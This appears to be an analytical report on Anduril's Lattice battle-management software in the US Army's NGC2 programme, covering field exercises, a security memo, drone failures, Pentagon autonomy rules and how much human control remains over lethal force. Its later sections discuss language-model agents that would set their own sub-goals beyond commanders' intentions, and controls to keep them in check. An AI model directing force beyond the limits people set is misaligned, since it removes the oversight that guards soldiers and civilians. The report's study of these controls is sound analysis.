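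The hardest test so far was Project Convergence Capstone 6, ten days in the Mojave Desert in July 2026 with about 10,000 soldiers and a live opposing force. A reporter spent four days there for DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) and spoke to dozens of soldiers, vendors and officials. Soldiers liked the real-time tracking of friendly units and some of the AI applications. They also described several problems:

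- Hardware overheated. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.
- Equipment lost its connection fairly often.
- Some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed.

The heat was a hardware problem, so it is weak evidence about Lattice. The lost connections could have come from the radios or the data layer, and the missing data could have been the fault of an application or the layer that supplies it. Army officials did not name the products that performed badly, so outsiders cannot tell which were at fault. Lawrence adds that soldiers were working with new drones that were not yet connected to NGC2, although the programme is meant to connect everything.

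Senior officers declared the event a success and decided to extend the system to more units. Ellis said it was "ready, but not done". That description fits the evidence better than Anduril's press releases or the harsher criticism.

### The security memo

On 5 September 2025, shortly before the first Ivy Sting, Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer at Army headquarters with authority over the prototype's security approval, wrote a memo calling it "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reports its main findings:

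- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance.
- The system kept no log of what users did, so misuse might go unnoticed.
- The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting review.

Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without being detected. Chiulli also complained in the memo of "a rush to get capabilities into the system", which Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

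Several companies shared responsibility. The flawed applications came from third parties, and Palantir said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. But access rules and activity logs are basic functions of the whole system, and Anduril led the team that built it. The public findings do not identify Lattice's own code as the cause. The prototype may have lacked the shared encryption keys described in the Lattice Mesh patent, or the team may have set the permissions far too loosely.

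Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Reuters a month later that the teams had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Security reviews are meant to find such flaws in early prototypes, and the Army deserves some credit for recording them so plainly. But the team should have built in access controls from the start, because the system will carry classified data and firing orders.

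The Army has since tightened its process. Joe Welch, who oversees its command-and-control modernisation, told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences alongside the exercises. Neither the Army nor Army Cyber Command has published results, so the public has the Army's word that the fixes worked but no independent retest. Chiulli seems to have become more comfortable with Anduril, because the Army quoted Chiulli in support of enterprise contracts when it announced the company's $20 billion one.

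### Stalled boats and crashed drones

The failure most directly tied to Lattice occurred in May 2025, when the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats off California. Boats running Lattice rejected their inputs and shut down to idle, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). An extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* describes crews towing the stranded boats until nine the next morning because they had become a hazard to other vessels. In a follow-up report, Navy personnel wrote that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added their own warnings. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

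Idling is a sensible response when a boat's software detects that its commands may be unreliable, and much better than continuing at speed. But several boats stopping together suggests a fault in Lattice, or in its connection to the boats' controls, rather than separate engine failures. Whenever an operator commands a large team of drones through one piece of software, a single fault can disable much of the team.

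The other reported accidents have weaker links to Lattice:

- **Ghost X.** One of these small helicopter drones crashed during Army training near Hohenfels, Germany, in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the problem, according to DroneXL (2025). An Army major said that the drone still needed better power management in extreme cold. Both are hardware problems.
- **Fury.** A mechanical failure damaged the engine of this uncrewed fighter during a ground test in August 2025.
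- **Altius.** Two of these winged drones crashed in separate tests at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 2025. One fell 8,000 feet, according to an Air Force test summary described in OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The cause is not public.
- **Dive-LD.** This underwater drone was already "dead in the water" when Iran seized it near the Strait of Hormuz in September 2026, as Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*, reports. Nothing public ties the breakdown to Lattice.

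Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that the Altius and Ghost X crashes were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, and that Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Crashes are normal during development, and a company that had none would probably not be testing hard enough. But readers can't calculate a crash rate from the flight hours without also knowing the number of flights and failures.

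Altius drones did poorly in combat in Ukraine, which is a better test than any range. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because Russian jamming often cut their communications and they failed to hit targets, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones struck a significant number of Russian targets, and Britain agreed in March 2025 to buy more Altius drones for Ukraine's navy. The reports blame vulnerability to jamming and do not say whether Lattice contributed, so they do not show that Lattice failed in combat. They do weaken the argument that an Anduril product will keep working against a serious opponent because the company designed it for poor communications.

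Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) covers a GAO finding that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace the Pentagon's operational test office, which is supposed to catch problems before weapons reach troops. In the Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI*, critics argue that industry leaders are also gaining influence over how the government buys and tests products in which they have a financial stake. This worry is reasonable, since many of the favourable figures for Lattice come from Anduril.

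### Could the Army leave Lattice?

When the Army hired Lockheed Martin to build a second NGC2 prototype, it said it wanted more competition. Less than a year later, Lockheed was helping to install Anduril's data layer, which also includes software from Palantir and Raft, a smaller data company. The Army still has a choice of suppliers for much of the rest of NGC2. In October 2026 it awarded $93.6 million to nine companies for NGC2 applications, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*.

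Anduril says that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system, and that outside firms can add sensors, applications and weapons without rebuilding the foundation. The developer kit does give those firms a way in, and it makes sensors and applications easier to replace. But each product that connects through Lattice makes Lattice itself harder to replace, because the Army would have to reconnect that product if it switched to another system. The data layer's small share of the budget therefore understates Anduril's bargaining power when the Army renews.

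The Army insists that the $20 billion contract "will not substitute for competition" on future programmes. Proof that it can change data layers at a tolerable cost would be a better safeguard, and the 25th Infantry Division will soon provide some as it moves from Lockheed's prototype to Lattice. Kramer told reporters that Anduril hopes to finish integrating its layer there by the end of 2026, about six months after the decision, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* (2026). If the division can switch that quickly, it could presumably also move away from Lattice. The same change would be far harder with 11 divisions and hundreds of connected products, so the Army should record what this one costs.

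## How much control do people keep over the force that Lattice directs?

In 2024, a reporter in California watched Lattice direct an attack drone. A person would have had to click before the drone could strike. Lattice does not always need that click, because a program can give it tasks, just as an operator can. How much control people have therefore depends on the customer's settings and the rules the customer must follow.

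Writers on the subject usually distinguish three arrangements:

- **Human in the loop:** the machine applies force only after a person approves that engagement.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine can act by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the machine acts by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it.

The same weapon can move between all three levels of human control. A person supervising a drone is out of the loop as soon as its radio link fails. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some American weapons could already act fully autonomously, and only policy makes them semi-autonomous. For such a weapon, the difference between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous is an order or a software setting, which outsiders cannot see.

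### Who decides at each step

An engagement has roughly six steps, and the public evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Step | Who decides | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Software | Sentry Towers pick out moving objects without an operator |
| Classifying | Software first, though a person can overrule it | Connected equipment usually assigns labels such as "hostile", and Lattice records the source of any override |
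| Ranking | Mostly software | Anduril advertises automatic prioritising but has not published its rules |
| Choosing an effector | Software proposes and a person picks | Lattice offered an attack drone in California, and several responses at the Army's Ivy Sting 5 exercise |
| Approving | A person in the California demonstration, otherwise the customer's choice | Lattice's task format accepts orders from people and from programs |
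| Guiding | Software | The attack drone in California flew out and locked on by itself |

The ranking step gets the least attention and probably deserves more. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, quotes Anduril's claim that Lattice automatically classifies, evaluates and prioritises data so that the right people see it. Suppose 40 objects are in the air near a base and the software shows the operator three of them as threats. If one of the three is a friendly drone, the operator may notice and refuse to fire, but only if they can see some evidence besides the label. If a fourth threat is among the other 37, the approval step doesn't help, because the operator gets no request to approve an attack on it.

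### Approving a shot or approving a zone

An attack drone flying at 180 km/h covers 50 metres a second. If a radar detects it 3 km from a base, and an interceptor must launch before the drone comes within 1 km, the operator has 40 seconds to decide. That is enough time to look at a camera picture, but if 20 drones arrive together, the operator has two seconds for each.

A commander can instead authorise a zone or a class of target in advance. For example, the commander might order the system to engage any uncrewed aircraft that enters a 3 km circle between midnight and 4 a.m., unless it identifies itself as friendly. The system can then fire on all 20 at once. The commander still exercises judgement, but about a rule rather than any particular drone. If a friendly drone returns that night with a broken transponder, a supervisor has to spot it among the 20 others and stop the interceptor in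 flight.

How much control people keep depends on how narrowly the rule limits the software. The software can get much more wrong under a month-long authorisation over a city than under a ten-minute one over empty desert, although both could count as "human on the loop".

The case for automation is strongest in this kind of defence. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day, along with 222 missiles. If defenders have to approve every shot, an attacker can win by sending more drones than they can respond to. Warships have had guns with automatic modes for decades for much the same reason. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop for every machine decision, according to The Washington Times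 (2024).

The argument is strongest when the targets are uncrewed machines close to a defended base, because most mistakes there destroy only a machine. It is much weaker for attacks on vehicles or people, where the attacker can often wait and a mistake can kill a civilian.

### Bolt-M, undersea vehicles and the YFQ-44A

Bolt-M is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and runs Lattice. When Anduril introduced it in October 2024, the company said the operator decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. The operator marks a target on a touchscreen, and the drone's software follows it. Anduril says the drone can finish the attack even if the target moves and the radio link fails.

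So Bolt-M has a human in the loop up to the order to strike, but possibly not afterwards. If it begins its run 1 km away at 20 metres a second and loses its link after ten seconds, nobody can call it off for the last 40 seconds. A crew can't recall an artillery shell either, but the shell lands roughly where they aimed it, whereas a drone may follow a truck into a crowded street that its operator never considered.

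Anduril also uses Lattice on its undersea vehicles, which can lose contact for far longer. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a vehicle such as the Dive-LD may be unreachable for hours or days unless it surfaces. Losing contact matters less while these vehicles only survey the seabed or listen for ships, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not cover unarmed platforms (DefenseScoop, 2023). But Anduril also sells a torpedo-like munition, Copperhead-M, for its larger undersea vehicles to carry. If a submerged vehicle attacked without surfacing for permission, its commander could only have authorised a zone or a class of target beforehand.

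The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed fighter that Anduril builds and calls Fury, shows that not every Anduril product is evidence about Lattice. It first flew in October 2025, and Anduril said that nobody was steering it by remote control. But the Air Force chose another company's software, Shield AI's Hivemind, to run its missions, so a poor tactical choice by Hivemind would not be a failure of Lattice. The Air Force says a person will decide whether to use the aircraft's weapons.

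### Anduril's position

Anduril's founders say that people should remain accountable for lethal force. Trae Stephens told the journalist Kara Swisher in 2024 that the company's technology keeps an accountable, responsible party in the loop for every decision that could involve lethal force. Palmer Luckey puts more weight on what machines can do better. In a talk at Pepperdine University that year, he asked where the moral high ground was in a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. A company spokesperson told TechCrunch that Luckey did not mean robots should be programmed to kill people on their own.

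Luckey is right that a weapon that can recognise a school bus is better than one that cannot. But that is a low standard, since more than 160 states have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, largely because mines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. For most of Lattice's work, a weapon that a person aims is a more relevant comparison, but making it requires error rates that Anduril does not publish. A drone can also search a large area, which gives it many more chances to make a mistake than a mine that stays in one place.

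Anduril also argues that the customer should set the rules. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Luckey sided with the Pentagon, arguing that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should regulate the military. That is a reasonable view of who should decide when a democracy uses force, but it leaves open who is responsible for the software's interface. Anduril designs what the operator sees, in what order, and how many clicks an attack takes, and a customer may never change the defaults.

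### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and had its last major revision in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone switches it on. It requires such weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

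The directive does not require a human in the loop, and American officials have argued that such a rule may not ensure human judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to United Nations talks as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgement. The delegation held that a commander can also exercise judgement by deciding where and when to use a well-tested automated weapon. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended should break off or ask for further instructions.

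Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. A later law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and to explain it, according to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

Two of the exemptions from senior review are very relevant to Lattice. The first covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds the targets, ranks them and guides the weapon. Bolt-M would probably qualify. The second covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks by objects such as drones and missiles, which describes much of Lattice's counter-drone work. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop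 (2023) that it does not comment on the review of particular weapons, so outsiders cannot check how it has classified any of them.

CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs other machines, and it names Lattice as an example. Its proposed wording is probably too broad, since it would include any software agent whose actions can lead to destruction. But the underlying point is good, because a review of an effector alone would not show how it behaves when different software picks its targets. The Army could also create new combinations of sensors, effectors and software much faster than officials could review them. At Yuma, Anduril's team connected an unfamiliar sensor and effector to Lattice in hours.

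### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, objected to the haste. He warned in a letter, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded system into causing them.

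The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters that would run the military's drone efforts and should begin work by October 2027, but does not mention a new directive. The 2023 text is therefore the best public guide to the rules, though a newer directive may already apply.

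Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's directive still required human judgement months after the January memo on AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the change when it says the memo "apparently removed" that requirement. The memo did press for faster adoption of AI, and it told the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

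The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to spell out what human judgement involves. Its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target
- a central store of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

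The House version was less specific, and neither was law when Liang wrote. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the Senate text doesn't specify what the required judgement would look like. Even so, the records would be a big improvement, because after a mistaken attack investigators could see what Lattice had shown the operator and what it had left out.

### Does a final click amount to control?

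Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, thinks a person's final approval of a strike can mean very little. She compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that the suspect was in the area and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. If the prosecutor then charges the suspect, we would explain the mistake by pointing to what the officer left out, not to the prosecutor's signature.

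Human staff have always chosen what their commanders see, but a commander can question an intelligence officer about what is missing and discipline one who hides something. For Lattice, the nearest equivalent would be for the operator to open the original camera picture, see which tracks the software had set aside and find out why. That would help only if the operator had time to do it.

One worry is that people who must approve many actions quickly will start to do so out of habit. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile, and the operators, who had little time, accepted that classification and fired. Patriot is a different system, so its errors are not evidence about Lattice's accuracy, but the incident shows that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard when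 the operator has no good reason to doubt the machine.

The Army could measure how well human approval catches errors, and a buyer would learn more from the result than from an assurance that a person is in the loop. In exercises, it could mix friendly drones and birds in with the targets, label some of them hostile, and count how often operators refuse to fire. If operators reject nine out of ten false targets when facing one target, but only two out of ten when facing 20, the approval step has mostly stopped working at the higher number.

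Human Rights Watch adds that opaque and unpredictable systems make it hard to hold operators or developers accountable. Officials reply that commanders are responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, and a CNN report carried by KTVZ confirms that this is the law. That rule makes it clear whom to blame, but it may be unfair, because a commander who authorised a zone on the basis of misleading test results may not have been careless. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame whoever was nearest, even though that person had little control. With Lattice, blame for a bad engagement might reasonably fall on the operator, the officer who chose the settings, Anduril or the sensor's maker, and nobody could tell which without detailed logs.

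### Language models

Davidovic's main argument is about a version of Lattice that may not exist. She takes Lattice as her leading example of battle-management software, but finds no public evidence that it is built on agents powered by large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She argues that such agents would be unsuitable for combining data and managing battles where lives are at stake. In outline:

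1. The processing of data largely determines why forces strike one target rather than another.
2. A language-model agent doing this work would interpret a commander's words, set its own sub-goals, send sensors to look for more evidence, and decide when to consult a person. It would also change its behaviour in light of what it remembered.
3. Neither the commander's intentions nor the developer's would then adequately explain the result.
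4. Human judgement has to form a meaningful part of that explanation, so a person's final approval would not be enough.

The third step is the most doubtful. If a commander orders an agent to find the truck that launched a drone from a particular valley, that order still explains much of what the agent does next. The argument is stronger when orders are vaguer. An agent told to "maintain air superiority" over a sector, one of Davidovic's examples, would have to decide most of the important questions itself.

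Davidovic also underrates ordinary fusion software, which she guesses "probably just displays the highest-confidence sensor output". Textbook methods have long weighted and merged conflicting readings without a language model. Lattice can therefore do much of this work with software whose rules engineers can write down and test, which is a reason not to give the work to an agent.

She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends other protections, such as testing people and machines together and keeping some controls that no language model interprets. For Lattice, one such control could be a simple program that blocks a weapon's release without a valid approval, whatever the agent recommends. That would protect the release step, but not the choice of what the operator sees.

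Language models may well become part of this work. In December 2024 Anduril and OpenAI announced a counter-drone defence partnership to explore how OpenAI's models could quickly combine urgent data and reduce the burden on operators. The announcement did not say that the models would approve attacks, or that they had become part of Lattice as soldiers use it, and Davidovic still found no public evidence of that 16 months later. A pilot giving spoken orders to Lattice for Mission Autonomy doesn't prove that the software uses a language model, because ordinary speech recognition can handle a fixed list of commands.

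The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, the Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people command groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language. Anduril has an obvious commercial reason to supply such software. According to Human Rights Watch, OpenAI agreed in February to let the Pentagon make "any lawful use" of its models, although OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out using them to direct autonomous weapons. A model that summarises radar tracks for an operator might stay within that limit and still raise Davidovic's problem.

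### The campaign for a treaty

Human Rights Watch wants governments to agree to a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others. It argues that machines would struggle to tell civilians from combatants or read subtle signs of a person's intentions, and that bias in their software could disproportionately harm women, people of color and people with disabilities. These objections apply most strongly to weapons that target people, and much less to an interceptor that chases drones over a military base.

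The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would limit the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale, and require human supervision. Under a treaty with these rules, an army could probably keep using Lattice to shoot down drones near a base, within tight limits. It could not authorise Lattice to send armed drones into a zone to attack whichever people the software classified as hostile.

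In September 2025, 42 states told the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons that its draft text was ready to be a basis for negotiations. That draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Davidovic notes that people might exercise this before a weapon is deployed as well as during an attack. Luckey has dismissed the diplomatic effort as a campaign by America's adversaries to keep Western countries from using AI in weapons. Russia may well ignore a treaty, and CSIS reports that Russia has come closest to fielding a fully autonomous attack drone. But many of the states and groups that want a treaty are not adversaries of the United States, and limits on attacking people would still let Western armies automate their defences against Russian drones.
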